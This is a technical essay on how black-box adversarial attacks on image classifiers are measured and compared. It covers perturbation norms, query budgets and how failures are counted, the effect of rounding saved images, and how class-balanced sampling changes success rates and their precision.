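| DeepFool | gradients | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Squaring the norm exaggerates the differences between attacks. The fast gradient sign method, which perturbs the image along the sign of the gradient, has ten times the Boundary Attack's score but only about three times its norm.

Chen and colleagues give a formula for the last column, 255 × d/√N for an l2 norm of d, rounded up to a whole number. They call the result the average number of "bits" per pixel, but the unit is grey levels and the figure is a root mean square, which is at least as large as the ordinary average and can be much larger if the attack concentrates its changes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *L_p-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, point out that the l2 norm doesn't limit how a change is distributed or how many pixels it touches. An l2 norm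 of 1 could mean that one colour value goes from black to full brightness or that all 150,528 values change by two thirds of a grey level, and the average per pixel fairly describes only the second case.

### The same attack at 0.12 and at 2.71

Chen and colleagues also ran the Boundary Attack on a ResNet-50. After 20,000 queries, the median l2 norm of its perturbations was 2.71, which is 22 times the 0.12 in the table above for the same attack and type of network.

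The query budget probably explains most of the gap. Brendel and colleagues needed 1.2 million queries per image for convergence, 60 times the 20,000 that Chen and colleagues allowed for the median of 2.71. The attack was still improving fast at 20,000 queries, as its median had been 31.95 at 5,000. On CIFAR-10, where the images are far smaller and attacks converge sooner, the two papers' results are much closer, with 0.13 reported by Brendel and colleagues and 0.21 and 0.27 by Chen and colleagues for their two networks.

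Other differences in set-up could explain part of the gap in results. The two papers used different images. Brendel and colleagues started from pure noise, while Chen and colleagues started from the source image with enough noise added that the network mislabelled it. The two ResNet-50s may also have had different weights.

Query budgets can reverse a ranking too. These are the median l2 norms that Chen and colleagues report for untargeted attacks on ImageNet:

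| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | Opt Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

The Opt Attack searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest. Its median perturbation norm is less than half the Boundary Attack's after 5,000 queries, but almost twice as large after 20,000. Its rank therefore depends on the query budget, falling from second at 5,000 queries to last at 20,000.

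Each median is uncertain because it comes from only 100 images, but the reversal isn't a fluke of the sample, since it appeared in all six combinations of dataset and network on which Chen and colleagues ran untargeted l2 attacks. In each, the Opt Attack had a smaller median than the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries and a larger one at 20,000. For two of the networks trained on the smaller datasets, the difference at 20,000 queries was tiny, 0.27 against 0.29 and 0.12 against 0.13. When they measured l-infinity norms on ImageNet, the Boundary Attack had the smaller median at all three query budgets.

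HopSkipJump performs much better than the other attacks throughout the table, but its figures don't necessarily carry over to other papers. Reza and colleagues ran it again on a ResNet-50, also untargeted and at the same resolution, and got medians of 13.42, 3.76 and 1.79 at the same three budgets. The last is more than twice the original 0.84. They also selected images differently, drawing 1,000 at random from those the network classified correctly, but neither paper isolates the cause of the difference.

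A discrepancy of that size can make comparisons between attacks misleading. Reza and colleagues measured a perturbation norm of 0.97 for SurFree after 20,000 queries. That looks slightly worse than the 0.84 originally reported for HopSkipJump, but it is only about half the 1.79 they measured for HopSkipJump in the same experiment.

### Areas under curves

Since rankings can depend on the query budget, some papers summarise results across a range of budgets. Reza and colleagues plot the median l2 norm against the number of queries, up to 20,000, and report the area under the curve. A smaller area means that the attack found small perturbations sooner. Dividing the area by 20,000 gives the median norm averaged over the query budget, which is easier to interpret. On ResNet-50, this average is 4.3 for HopSkipJump (area 86,531) and 2.7 for SurFree (area 54,575).

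The area depends heavily on the start of the run, when norms are largest. Reza and colleagues propose two attacks, CGBA for decision boundaries that curve gently and CGBA-H for those that curve sharply. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, CGBA-H has the smaller area (36,460 compared with 37,195), but CGBA has the smaller median norm at every listed budget from 2,500 queries upwards, ending at 0.59 compared with 0.62.

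Joining the published medians with straight lines gives an estimate of how this happens. Between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, which is 95% of the budget, the area is about 23,900 for CGBA and 24,800 for CGBA-H, so CGBA does better over that range. The first 1,000 queries contribute roughly a third of each attack's total area and put CGBA-H ahead overall. Someone with a budget of 20,000 queries per image cares mostly about the final perturbation norm, which is lower for CGBA, so ranking by total area gives them the wrong order, though by a small margin.

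The same estimate casts doubt on one of the published areas. GeoDA, an attack that treats the boundary as flat, has a listed area of 129,362 on ResNet-50, but its medians after the first 1,000 queries account for only about 60,000 of that. To make up the rest, its median would have to average about 70 over the first 1,000 queries, compared with about 23 for HopSkipJump. Yet GeoDA had the lower median of the two by the 1,000th query. Reza and colleagues gave all the attacks the same random starting points, so a misprint seems more likely than such a poor start.

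Scionis and colleagues rank defences whose curves cross by the area under a different curve, robust accuracy against the norm limit. On CIFAR-10, for example, a network trained against l-infinity attacks still classifies 70.3% of test images correctly at an l2 limit of 0.5, the usual reference value, while a network trained against three norms at once classifies 58.9% correctly. The curves cross at a larger limit, beyond which the second network is more accurate.

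Their index divides a defence's area by that of a hypothetical defence that withstands, on each image, the largest change that any network in the comparison withstands. The network trained against three norms scores slightly higher on this index, at 60.4% against 59.5%, although it is 11 points behind at the reference limit.

This area has a simple meaning. Each image adds 1/n to the height of the curve until the limit reaches that image's distance, so

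$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

where n is the number of test images, ρ(ε) is robust accuracy, and d_i is the distance found for image i, or zero if the network misclassifies it anyway. The area under the robustness curve is the mean distance. It no longer depends on a chosen limit, but it brings back the mean's sensitivity to large values, and a defence can climb the ranking by being extremely robust on a minority of images. Whether that is desirable depends on the use. Scionis and colleagues themselves call the area a complement to the curves and advise choosing a defence by where along the curve robustness matters most.

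Keeping the whole curve also lets an experimenter stop some evaluations early. The distance an attack has found can only shrink as it makes more queries, so a defence's curve can only move down. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, more queries can't raise it. Scionis and colleagues demonstrate this with white-box attacks, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as a query, but the argument holds for any attack that keeps its best result.

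### Saving the picture

All these distances apply only if the classifier receives exactly the values that the attack computed. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so saving the picture rounds the values, which can undo the attack.

Attacks that follow the decision boundary are especially vulnerable to rounding. HopSkipJump ends with a binary search between the source image and a misclassified one. For l2 attacks, the search stops when the remaining interval is N^(−3/2) of the distance between the two images, where N is the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is about one part in 58 million. The resulting image is barely on the wrong side of the boundary, and rounding moves it by far more than that margin.

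*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* used as a baseline a version of HopSkipJump that alters an image through a generative model instead of changing the pixels directly. Many of the resulting images returned to their original class when saved as 8-bit images. A ResNet-50's accuracy under this attack was 37.9% with 360 queries per image and 45.2% with 7,200. The attack was less effective with more queries because they brought its images closer to the originals and left them on the decision boundary. The paper doesn't report how many images reverted at each query count, and the number might be higher or lower for an attack on raw pixels.

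The converted norms suggest that pixel attacks have the same problem. The Boundary Attack's median norm of 0.12 on ResNet-50 is a root-mean-square change of 0.08 grey levels per value. If the source image holds whole grey levels, rounding erases any change smaller than half a level. With a root mean square of 0.08, at most 2.6% of the values can change by half a level or more, so rounding a typical adversarial image when saving it would restore at least 97% of its values. CGBA's median of 0.59 after 20,000 queries is still a root-mean-square change of only 0.39 grey levels.

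The unrounded distance is the right quantity for studying the geometry of a classifier's decision boundary. To test whether an image file would fool the classifier, the experimenter should first round the pixel values, then query the classifier once more and measure the norm of the rounded change. If the rounded image no longer fools the classifier, it counts as a failure with an infinite norm, unless the attack goes on to find a change that survives rounding.

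## Counting queries when some attacks fail

Checking a rounded image takes one more query. That hardly matters for an attack that needs thousands of queries, but it does for some recent attacks with reported medians of one query per image. Failed attacks affect query counts much more, because the experimenter has to decide what number, if any, to record for each failure.

### What counts as a query

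A decision-based attack first needs a misclassified starting image, and each candidate it tries takes a query. It then uses more queries to search along a path for the decision boundary and to test nearby pictures so it can estimate a better direction. HopSkipJump's binary search for the boundary, to within one part in 58 million, takes 26 queries each time. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, describe boundary search and direction estimation as the core of most decision-based attacks. A score-based attack usually uses one query on the source image to learn its starting score, then at least one on every change it tries.

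Papers start counting queries at different points. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that covers small parts of an image with thin coloured rectangles. It counts one query for each altered image but leaves out the initial classification of the source image. An attack that succeeds on the first altered image therefore counts as one query, although the victim model classified two images. The attack averages 796 queries on ResNet-50 in one of the paper's main tests, so the missing query is negligible there.

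The query counts are harder to interpret in *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose attack, JAD, produces adversarial images with a generative model. According to the text, JAD queries the victim about several candidates at each of the 50 generation steps. In the pseudocode, JAD instead runs the search on surrogate models and queries the victim only to check each resulting image. JAD's reported average of 3.29 queries on ResNet-50 fits the pseudocode much better. Work on surrogates takes local computing time but no queries to the victim, so an attack with a low query count may still require a lot of computation.

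### Averages over successes

The simplest way to handle failures is to average the queries over only the successful attacks. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, consider this average useful but warn that it gives "a false sense" for attacks with a low success rate. The images on which an attack fails are mostly those that would have needed the most queries, so leaving them out lowers the average.

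Suppose two attacks run on the same 1,000 images with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on 95% of them, averaging 900 queries per success, and attack B succeeds on 60%, averaging 300. B's average could be lower only because B fails on harder images. For example, A might average 300 queries on the easiest 600 images and 1,929 on the next 350, which gives 900 overall. An attack that used as many queries as A on each of the first 600 images and failed on the rest would have B's results.

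The median over successes has the same problem. It is the query count of roughly the 475th fastest image for A and the 300th for B. In general, with a success rate s, the median over successes is the s/2 quantile over all attacked images, so the comparison favors the attack with the lower success rate.

### Charging failures at the full budget

The experimenter can instead charge each failure the full budget. Write m for the mean over successes, s for the success rate and Q for the budget. The mean over all attacked images, M, and the number of queries per success are then

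$$M=s\,m+(1-s)\,Q,\qquad \frac{M}{s}=m+\frac{1-s}{s}\,Q$$

A uses 855,000 queries on its successes and 500,000 on its failures, and B uses 180,000 and 4,000,000.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 60% |
| Mean over successes | 900 | 300 |
| Mean over all images, failures charged 10,000 | 1,355 | 4,180 |
| Queries per success, failures charged 10,000 | 1,426 | 6,967 |
| Mean over successes, divided by success rate | 947 | 500 |

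Once failures count, A is about three times as efficient by the mean over all images and almost five times by queries per success.

Real attacks can swap ranks in the same way. Li, Ji and colleagues report both means for their score-based attack, PPBA, and several earlier ones, with a limit of 2,000 queries. Their means over all images match the formula if each failure counts as 2,000 queries. The table compares PPBA with Bandits-TD, an attack that estimates gradients, under an l-infinity limit of 0.05. The last column is calculated from the others.

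| Victim | Attack | Success rate | Mean over successes | Mean over all images | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Bandits-TD | 84.9% | 409 | 648 | 763 |
| ResNet-50 | PPBA | 96.6% | 427 | 481 | 498 |
| VGG-16 | Bandits-TD | 87.7% | 238 | 454 | 518 |
| VGG-16 | PPBA | 98.2% | 337 | 367 | 374 |

On VGG-16, Bandits-TD averages 29% fewer queries than PPBA over successful attacks, but 24% more over all images. PPBA has the lower mean over all images as long as each failure is counted as more than about 1,160 queries, and the failed attacks were allowed 2,000.

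With this rule, however, the mean depends on the query budget. If B had a budget of 20,000 queries per image and still succeeded on only the same 600 images, its mean would rise from 4,180 to 8,180. Means from papers with different budgets are therefore not comparable, even if both papers count each failed attack as using the full budget.

### The ratio of queries to success

BlackboxBench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, reports an average query number (AQN), a median query number (MQN) and a success rate (ASR) for each query attack. It also divides AQN by ASR to compare how hard different victim models are to attack. A higher ratio is supposed to mean a harder victim.

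Whether this ratio makes sense depends on how AQN counts failed attacks. If AQN includes them at the full query budget, the ratio is the number of queries per success, 1,426 for A and 6,967 for B. If AQN covers only successes, the ratio is 947 for A and 500 for B, which wrongly makes B look more efficient. The benchmark's supplement defines both AQN and MQN over successful attacks.

The ratio does penalise failure, but too lightly. It can be rewritten as

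$$\frac{m}{s}=m+\frac{1-s}{s}\,m$$

which is the formula for queries per success with m in place of Q. In effect, the ratio charges a failed attack the average cost of a successful one. Each of B's failures costs 300 queries in this calculation, although B actually spent 10,000. The lower an attack's average over successes, the less it pays for failing. The two measures agree when the attack never fails, since both then equal m.

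Other parts of the benchmark treat failures differently. When Zheng and colleagues resample their test images, their formula for the average divides by all 1,000 images, which requires some value for each failure. Their plot of individual images shows failed decision-based attacks as a cluster at the top, beyond 10,000 queries. For score-based attacks, the same plot shows zero queries for every image on which the attack could not be initialised. The victim model probably already misclassified these images, since a score-based attack has to start from a correctly labelled one. Like norms of zero, these zero counts would lower an average. The definition of AQN suggests that it excludes them, but anyone recalculating the averages from the raw counts would need to remove them.

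### Failures as censored observations

An attack that fails after 10,000 queries would have needed some unknown number above 10,000, if it could have succeeded at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. Leaving failures out of the average query count biases it downwards, and counting each failure as 10,000 queries treats a lower bound as the exact value.

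A curve of success against queries avoids both problems. It plots F(q), the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds within q queries. Failures stay in the denominator but never raise the curve, and the curve stops at the query budget because results beyond it are unknown. The curve's height at q queries is the success rate for a budget of q. As on a norm curve, the median over all images is the number of queries at which the curve reaches 50%, if it does.

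*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) uses the same kind of curve to compare general optimisation algorithms, which also search by trial and error. If the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the horizontal gap between two curves shows how many times faster one algorithm is. Zheng and colleagues plot success against queries for score-based attacks. For decision-based attacks, they hold the success rate at 100% and plot the size of the change to the image instead.

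Minimum-norm attacks can have a success curve too. Once the experimenter picks a norm limit, an image's query count is the number of queries the attack makes until it first finds a successful change within that limit. One run gives a count for every limit, just as Hansen and colleagues record a running time for every target value that a run reaches.

Li, Ji and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it. It works out much like the area under a robustness curve. With n attacked images and a count of q_i for image i, set to Q for failures,

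$$\int_0^Q F(q)\,dq=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Q-q_i)=Q-M$$

The area is 8,645 for A and 5,820 for B. It contains the same information as the mean over all images. In the 2020 paper's tests with an l2 limit, all 18 published areas are within seven queries of 2,000 minus that mean. The paper introduces the area because images with very large query counts strongly influence the average, but they influence the area just as much. The plotted curves are more informative because they show at which budgets one attack is ahead.

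### Expected running time

Research on optimisation has a standard measure for algorithms that sometimes fail. Hansen and colleagues add up all the evaluations from successful and failed runs and divide by the number of successes. The result estimates the expected running time of an algorithm that starts again after every failure. If each run succeeds with probability p, an average of (1 − p)/p failed runs come before the first success, so

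$$E[\text{total}]=E[\text{successful run}]+\frac{1-p}{p}\,E[\text{failed run}]$$

For B, an average of two thirds of a failed run comes before each success, which gives 300 + 6,667 = 6,967 queries. This matches the number of queries per success in the table because B's failures did use the whole budget.

The two measures differ if an attack gives up early, because expected running time counts only the queries the attack made. If B abandoned each of its 400 failures after 2,000 queries, its expected running time would be 1,633. If it gave up after 1,000, the figure would be 967, lower than A's 1,426. Giving up early can save queries for someone who needs misclassified images and doesn't care which ones, but it doesn't help someone who needs a particular image. A might also do better with an earlier stopping point, so the comparison partly depends on the stopping rules. Hansen and colleagues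 acknowledge that their measure can depend heavily on such rules, and note that this is an advantage if the rule is considered part of the algorithm.

The measure also assumes that all the problems in the set have similar running times, which is doubtful for images. Zheng and colleagues found some images on which every attack they tested either failed or needed a very large number of queries. Suppose an attack always succeeds on half of the images and always fails on the rest. Its expected running time is finite, but restarting it will never help on the images where it fails. For a set like this, the measure gives the expected number of queries needed to obtain one adversarial example if the attacker moves to a new random image after each failure. To find out whether restarting helps on the same image, the experimenter has to run the attack on it several times with different random choices.

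The estimate is unreliable when successes are rare. Hansen and colleagues note that even four successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none in 15 at the 5% level. They also warn that if the benchmark's budget cuts runs short and fewer than half succeed, the estimate is probably too pessimistic at or beyond that budget, because some runs might have succeeded a little later.

### Query counts in papers from 2025 and 2026

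Recent papers still use different rules for counting failures, and some don't state theirs. *Latent Danger Zone* reports average and median queries under a budget of 1,000 without explaining how it treats failures, but the rule can be inferred from its results. RayS, an earlier decision-based attack used as a baseline, succeeds on 9.52% of images in a targeted test on ResNet-50, with an average of 303 queries. If each failure counted as 1,000 queries, failures alone would add about 905 to the average, so the 303 must be an average over successes only.

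In the untargeted test on the same network, RayS succeeds on 97.55% of images with an average of 244 queries. The published average for the targeted attack is only 24% higher. If each failure is counted as 1,000 queries, however, the targeted attack uses about 9,800 queries per success, 36 times the untargeted attack's 270. The 9,800 figure is rough and probably too high, because a larger budget might have turned some failures into successes. Even so, the 24% difference is misleading, because RayS almost always succeeds in the untargeted test and rarely does in the targeted one.

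In the same results, MCG-Attack, which combines queries with surrogate models, succeeds on 4.34% of images in the targeted test, with an average of 404 queries and a median of zero. Either at least half of its successes needed no counted query, or the median includes failures recorded as zeros and the average doesn't. In the untargeted test, its median is one.

Gupta and colleagues do state their rule, which is to count each failed attack as using the full query limit. Their comparison includes TPA, an older attack that pastes textured patches onto the image. With a limit of 5,000 queries and patches covering 1% of the image, TPA succeeds on 38% of images against ResNet-50 and averages 3,519 queries. Failed attacks contribute 3,100 queries to that average. Doubling the limit raises the success rate to 51% and the average to 5,705, so TPA looks worse by this average even though it succeeds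 on more images.

If the results for both limits come from a single run, raising the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries must increase the average by 5,000 times the average share of images still unsolved over that range. That share falls from 62% to 49%, so the increase must be between 2,450 and 3,100 queries. TPA's published increase is 2,186, so its two averages can't come from one run under the stated rule. The attack may have used different settings for the two limits, or an earlier paper may have counted failures differently, since Gupta and colleagues took TPA's results from the literature and say that the comparison is not fully matched. In the same test, the average for their own attack rises by 424 queries, which is within the 360 to 500 that its success rates imply.

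### Queries with unequal costs

All these counts treat every query as equally expensive. Salmani and colleagues replace the count with a weighted sum. If a query costs c when the victim returns the source image's original label and 1 when it returns any other label, then

$$\text{total cost}=c\,N_{\text{source}}+N_{\text{other}}$$

where the two N's are the numbers of queries of each kind. Ordinary counting is the case c = 1. As c grows without limit, only the first kind matters.

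The choice of c can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose one attack needs 1,000 queries, 500 of which return the original label, while another needs 2,000, of which only 100 do. If each query that returns the original label counts as c queries, the first attack has the lower total at c = 1. At c = 10, its total is 5,500 and the second attack's is 2,900. The totals are equal at c = 3.5. Readers can apply their own value of c if a paper reports both the total number of queries and the number that return the original label. Salmani and colleagues do this in one comparison, plotting the second number against the first for attacks that reach a median l2 norm of 10.

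When queries have unequal costs, two failed attacks that both use 10,000 queries may have different total costs. At c = 10, a failure costs 55,000 if half of its queries return the original label and 19,000 if a tenth do. The experimenter then has to count both kinds of query for failed images too, or set the budget in units of cost.

### What to report

The full curve of success rate against queries is the most useful result to report, along with the query budget and the number of attacked images. Readers can use the curve and these figures to calculate the success rate at any smaller budget, the median query count over all images, and the mean for any query count assigned to failed attacks. If there is only room for a table, it should give the success rate, the mean query count over successful attacks, the rule for counting failures, and whether failed attacks used the whole budget. Papers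 should specify which queries the count includes, especially for attacks that often succeed on the first try.

Reporting the mean query count over the images that all the compared attacks solve also helps, because it shows which attack is faster on the same images. If B is identical to A except that it gets stuck on some images, both average 300 queries on the 600 images they both solve, and B no longer appears faster.

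This last comparison is biased towards easy images, though, and the weakest attack largely determines which images remain. It leaves out the 350 images that only A solves, so it ignores A's success on them. As with image sets shared by several victims, adding a third attack can shrink the set and change the means of A and B. An attack that is slow on easy images but good on hard ones will look worse than it is. If a random attack usually needs 12,000 queries on some image, that image enters the shared set only when a lucky run finishes within 10,000, which makes the attack look faster than it normally is. Papers should therefore report the number of shared images next to the mean, along with each attack's success rate on the full set.

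## What class-balanced sampling changes

Classifiers are more accurate on some classes than on others, and attacks probably succeed more often on some classes too. Success rates, median norms and query counts therefore depend on how many images of each class the experimenter takes. A class-balanced sample has the same number of images from each class it includes. Balancing can change what an average measures, and it can make the result more or less certain depending on how many classes the sample covers.

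### How papers choose their images

Most attack papers describe their sample in a sentence or two. The table compares the ImageNet samples of seven papers with those of two competitions. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a contest that let entrants change images without a norm limit. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference that produced the 1,000-image ImageNet-compatible dataset.

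| Test | Images | Correct-only filter | Class rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack (Brendel and colleagues) | 250 | not stated | not stated |
| SimBA (Guo and colleagues) | 1,000 | yes | not stated |
| PPBA (Li and colleagues) | 1,000 | not stated | one per class |
| HopSkipJump (Chen and colleagues) | 100 | yes | ten from each of ten random classes |
| CGBA (Reza and colleagues) | 1,000 | yes | none, random draw |
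| BlackboxBench, query attacks (Zheng and colleagues) | 1,000 | apparently not | one per class |
| Dashed Line Defense (Fu and colleagues) | 1,000 | yes | one per class |
| 2021 competition | 15,000 | yes, for the target models | 15 per class |
| NIPS 2017 set | 1,000 | in effect, for one classifier | not stated |

On smaller datasets, Chen and colleagues spread 1,000 correctly classified images evenly over all the classes, giving 100 per class on CIFAR-10 and ten per class on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Brendel and colleagues instead drew 1,000 images at random.

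### The NIPS 2017 images

The organisers of the 2017 contest wanted images that nobody could tune an attack or a defence to in advance. Kurakin and colleagues therefore collected pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave entrants 1,000 images as a development set and kept another 5,000 secret for final scoring. The set in use today has 1,000 images, so it must be the development set.

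Later papers often get this origin wrong. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025) describes the images as a random draw from ImageNet, and *TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places them in the ImageNet validation set. The difference matters because the labelling method filters the images. The check by hand should have caught any image that the labelling classifier got wrong, so at least one ImageNet network classifies the remaining images correctly. Other networks tend to get them right too. Xue and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 misclassified only 7.0% of the unaltered images, whereas this type of network usually misclassifies a fifth to a quarter of the validation set.

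The filter doesn't remove every image that a network misclassifies before any attack, though. Across eight networks, the share of such images ran from 3.8% for Swin-B, a vision transformer, to 19.9% for Inception-v3. Xue and colleagues count these images as successes. One of their baselines, the recolouring attack ColorFool, scores 6.1% against Swin-B, so more than half of its apparent successes may be mistakes that Swin-B makes anyway. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework in which people judge adversarial images, rejects the set partly because attackers could get such images "for free". It also objects that some pictures carry watermarks or already look altered.

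Two papers can use this set and still calculate success rates over different numbers of images. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) tests an attack that edits an image's background, weather or materials. It reports success rates to two decimal places, but rates over 1,000 images would need only one. All five ResNet-50 rates match a whole number of images out of 932, and all five Swin rates match a whole number out of 957. Song, Go and Jung evidently kept only the images that each victim model classified correctly. The implied clean accuracy of 93.2% for ResNet-50 is almost the same as the 93.0% in *TRAIL*.

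The set is not balanced either. Song and colleagues count 430 classes in it, an average of 2.3 images per class, so more than half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are missing. Adding images from the same 430 classes would not show how an attack does on the other 570. The set has also lost the advantage the organisers wanted, because researchers have been developing attacks on it for nine years. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) presents the method that won both attack tracks of the contest. The 2026 transfer benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* uses that method as the default base for many newer attacks and tests them on the development images. The set is still convenient for comparing attacks on the same images, but a success rate on it is a poor estimate of the rate on ImageNet as a whole.

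### Two averages from the same classes

Suppose a dataset has two classes of equal size. The victim classifier correctly classifies 90% of class 1 and 40% of class 2, and an attack fools it on 60% of the correctly classified images in class 1 and 95% of those in class 2. If the experimenter draws at random from all correctly classified images, about 69% of the sample comes from class 1, and the expected success rate is 70.8%. If the experimenter draws equal numbers of these images from each class, the expected success rate is 77.5%.

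Both are weighted averages of the success rates in the separate classes. Write n_c for the number of images in class c, a_c for the victim's clean accuracy on it, s_c for the success rate on its correctly classified images, and K for the number of classes. Then

$$S_{\text{random}}=\frac{\sum_c n_c\,a_c\,s_c}{\sum_c n_c\,a_c},\qquad S_{\text{balanced}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_c s_c$$

The success rate on a random draw measures how often the attack works on an image that the victim gets right, if images arrive in the same proportions as in the dataset. This is the rate to use when calculating robust accuracy. In the example, clean accuracy is 65%, so robust accuracy is 0.65 × (1 − 0.708), or 19%. The balanced rate would wrongly give 14.6%. The balanced rate measures success on the average class, which suits someone who cares equally about every class, including those that the victim seldom recognises.

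If the classes are the same size, the gap between the two rates has a simple form:

$$S_{\text{random}}-S_{\text{balanced}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a_c,s_c)}{\bar a}$$

Here ā is the mean clean accuracy, and the covariance is taken over classes. Differences between classes create a gap only if success rises or falls with clean accuracy. Success probably falls as clean accuracy rises, because images from a class that the victim model often misclassifies should lie closer to the decision boundary. The balanced rate would then be the higher of the two.

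The gap is probably smaller in practice than in the two-class example. Suppose clean accuracy averages 75% across classes with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, attack success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation between the two is −0.5. The gap is then 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.20 / 0.75 = 0.02, or two points. It is smaller for an attack that succeeds on nearly every image, because success rates then vary little between classes. Two points is still enough to change the ranking of attacks with similar success rates if their papers sampled images differently.

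### Filtering before or after balancing

The ImageNet validation set has 50 images of every class, so a random draw from all of it is already balanced on average. Keeping only the images that the model classifies correctly makes the classes unequal, so it matters whether this filter is applied before or after sampling.

Suppose the experimenter takes 100 images from each class in the example and then removes those the victim misclassifies. This leaves 90 images from class 1 and 40 from class 2, and the attack succeeds on 54 and 38 of them. The success rate is 92/130, or 70.8%, the same as for a random draw. If the experimenter filters first and then takes 100 correctly classified images from each class, the attack succeeds on 60 and 95 of them, which gives 77.5%. Replacing each misclassified image with a correctly classified one from the same class has the same effect as filtering first.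 "One correct image per class" could describe any of these procedures, but if a one-per-class sample still has exactly 1,000 images after filtering, the experimenter must have filtered first or found replacements, unless the victim made no mistakes.

An experimenter who removed misclassified images before balancing the classes can still recover the success rate for randomly drawn images by weighting each result by the victim model's clean accuracy on that image's class. Measuring this accuracy on the whole validation set takes 50,000 queries, no more than Chen and colleagues allowed for attacking two images.

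When the victim misclassifies every image of a class, the success rate for that class is zero divided by zero, so a balanced sample can't include it. A random draw gives the class no weight automatically. In a balanced test, the experimenter has to leave the class out and report the omission, because replacing it with an extra image from another class would count the other class twice. Leaving out five of 1,000 classes can't change the average by more than half a percentage point, but the problem grows when several victims must all classify an image correctly. The 2021 competition needed 15 images per class, so every class had to have at least 15 validation images, out of 50, that the target models classified correctly.

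A class can also drop out because the attack finds nothing that works on it. Such a class should be counted as a failure, since leaving it out would hide a real failure of the attack. Song and colleagues take editing instructions that fooled a classifier on one image and reuse them on 50 other images of the same class. If their attack finds no working instruction for a class, they count all 50 images as failures.

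### When balance reduces sampling error

An attack tends to have similar results on two images of the same class. Let r be the correlation between their outcomes, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Then r equals the variance of the success rate across classes divided by S(1 − S), where S is the overall success rate. In the two-class example, with the classes weighted equally, r is 0.031/0.174, or about 0.18.

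For a random sample of n images, the variance of the measured success rate is S(1 − S)/n. Taking one image from every class multiplies this variance by 1 − r, because the mix of classes no longer varies between samples. With r = 0.1, 1,000 images spread over all 1,000 classes give about the same precision as 1,110 drawn at random. This requires no extra images, but the gain is small, since the standard error falls by only 5%.

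Taking many images from a few classes has the opposite effect. If the experimenter picks classes at random and takes m images from each, every result is correlated with m − 1 others in the sample, and the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat S)=\frac{S(1-S)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\,r\bigr]$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of images by it gives the size of a random sample that would be equally precise. For ten images from each of ten classes and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 100 images give the same precision as a random sample of about 53. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error rises from 5.0 to 6.9 percentage points. The table shows how quickly precision falls as r and the number of images per class increase.

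| Sample | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images, 100 classes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 images, 10 classes | 85 | 53 | 27 |
| 1,000 images, 10 classes | 336 | 92 | 33 |

Adding images can't make up for having few classes. With ten classes and r = 0.1, the sample never gives a more precise estimate than 100 random images would, however large it gets. A thousand images from ten classes give a less precise estimate than a hundred images from a hundred classes, and require ten times as many queries.

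The ImageNet medians that Chen and colleagues report are therefore less certain than their 100 images suggest. This may partly explain why Reza and colleagues later measured a median norm twice as large for the same attack. It matters less for comparisons within the HopSkipJump paper, because every attack was run on the same images and a class that is easy for one attack is likely to be easy for the others. The added uncertainty doesn't apply to the paper's CIFAR-10 results, because they cover all ten of the dataset's classes. There, 1,000 images spread evenly over the classes are slightly better than a random sample.

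### Differences between classes

Calculating r requires success rates for individual classes, but papers almost always publish only the overall average. An experimenter with a few images per class can make a rough but useful estimate of r from the results already recorded, without running more queries.

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) provides the closest evidence. It grouped the classes using ImageNet's own hierarchy and found that adversarial examples from certain groups are mostly misclassified within the same group, such as one dog breed as another. An untargeted attack on an image of a beagle can succeed by changing the label to any of 119 other breeds, many of them similar, while a class with no close neighbours has no such easy alternatives. This is a reason to expect success rates to differ between classes, though it doesn't show by how much.

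Similar classes may also share their vulnerability to attack, which makes sampling only a few classes even riskier. Dog breeds are 12% of ImageNet's classes. A random choice of ten classes contains no dogs about 28% of the time and three or more breeds about 11% of the time, so dogs could be none of the images or 30% of them. With one image per class, they are always 12%. That share depends on how ImageNet divides dogs into classes. If ImageNet had a single class for all dogs, they would make up about a thousandth of a balanced sample, and changing the prediction from beagle to basset hound would not count as a success.

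Correlation within classes is probably strongest when an attack reuses something across a class. The instruction test by Song and colleagues covers 21,500 images, 50 from each of 430 classes. If the within-class correlation r were 0.3, the design effect would be 15.7, and the test would be about as precise as one with 1,370 independent images. The formula somewhat understates the precision here, because the 430 classes are a large share of the 1,000, but precision still depends more on the number of classes than on the number of images.

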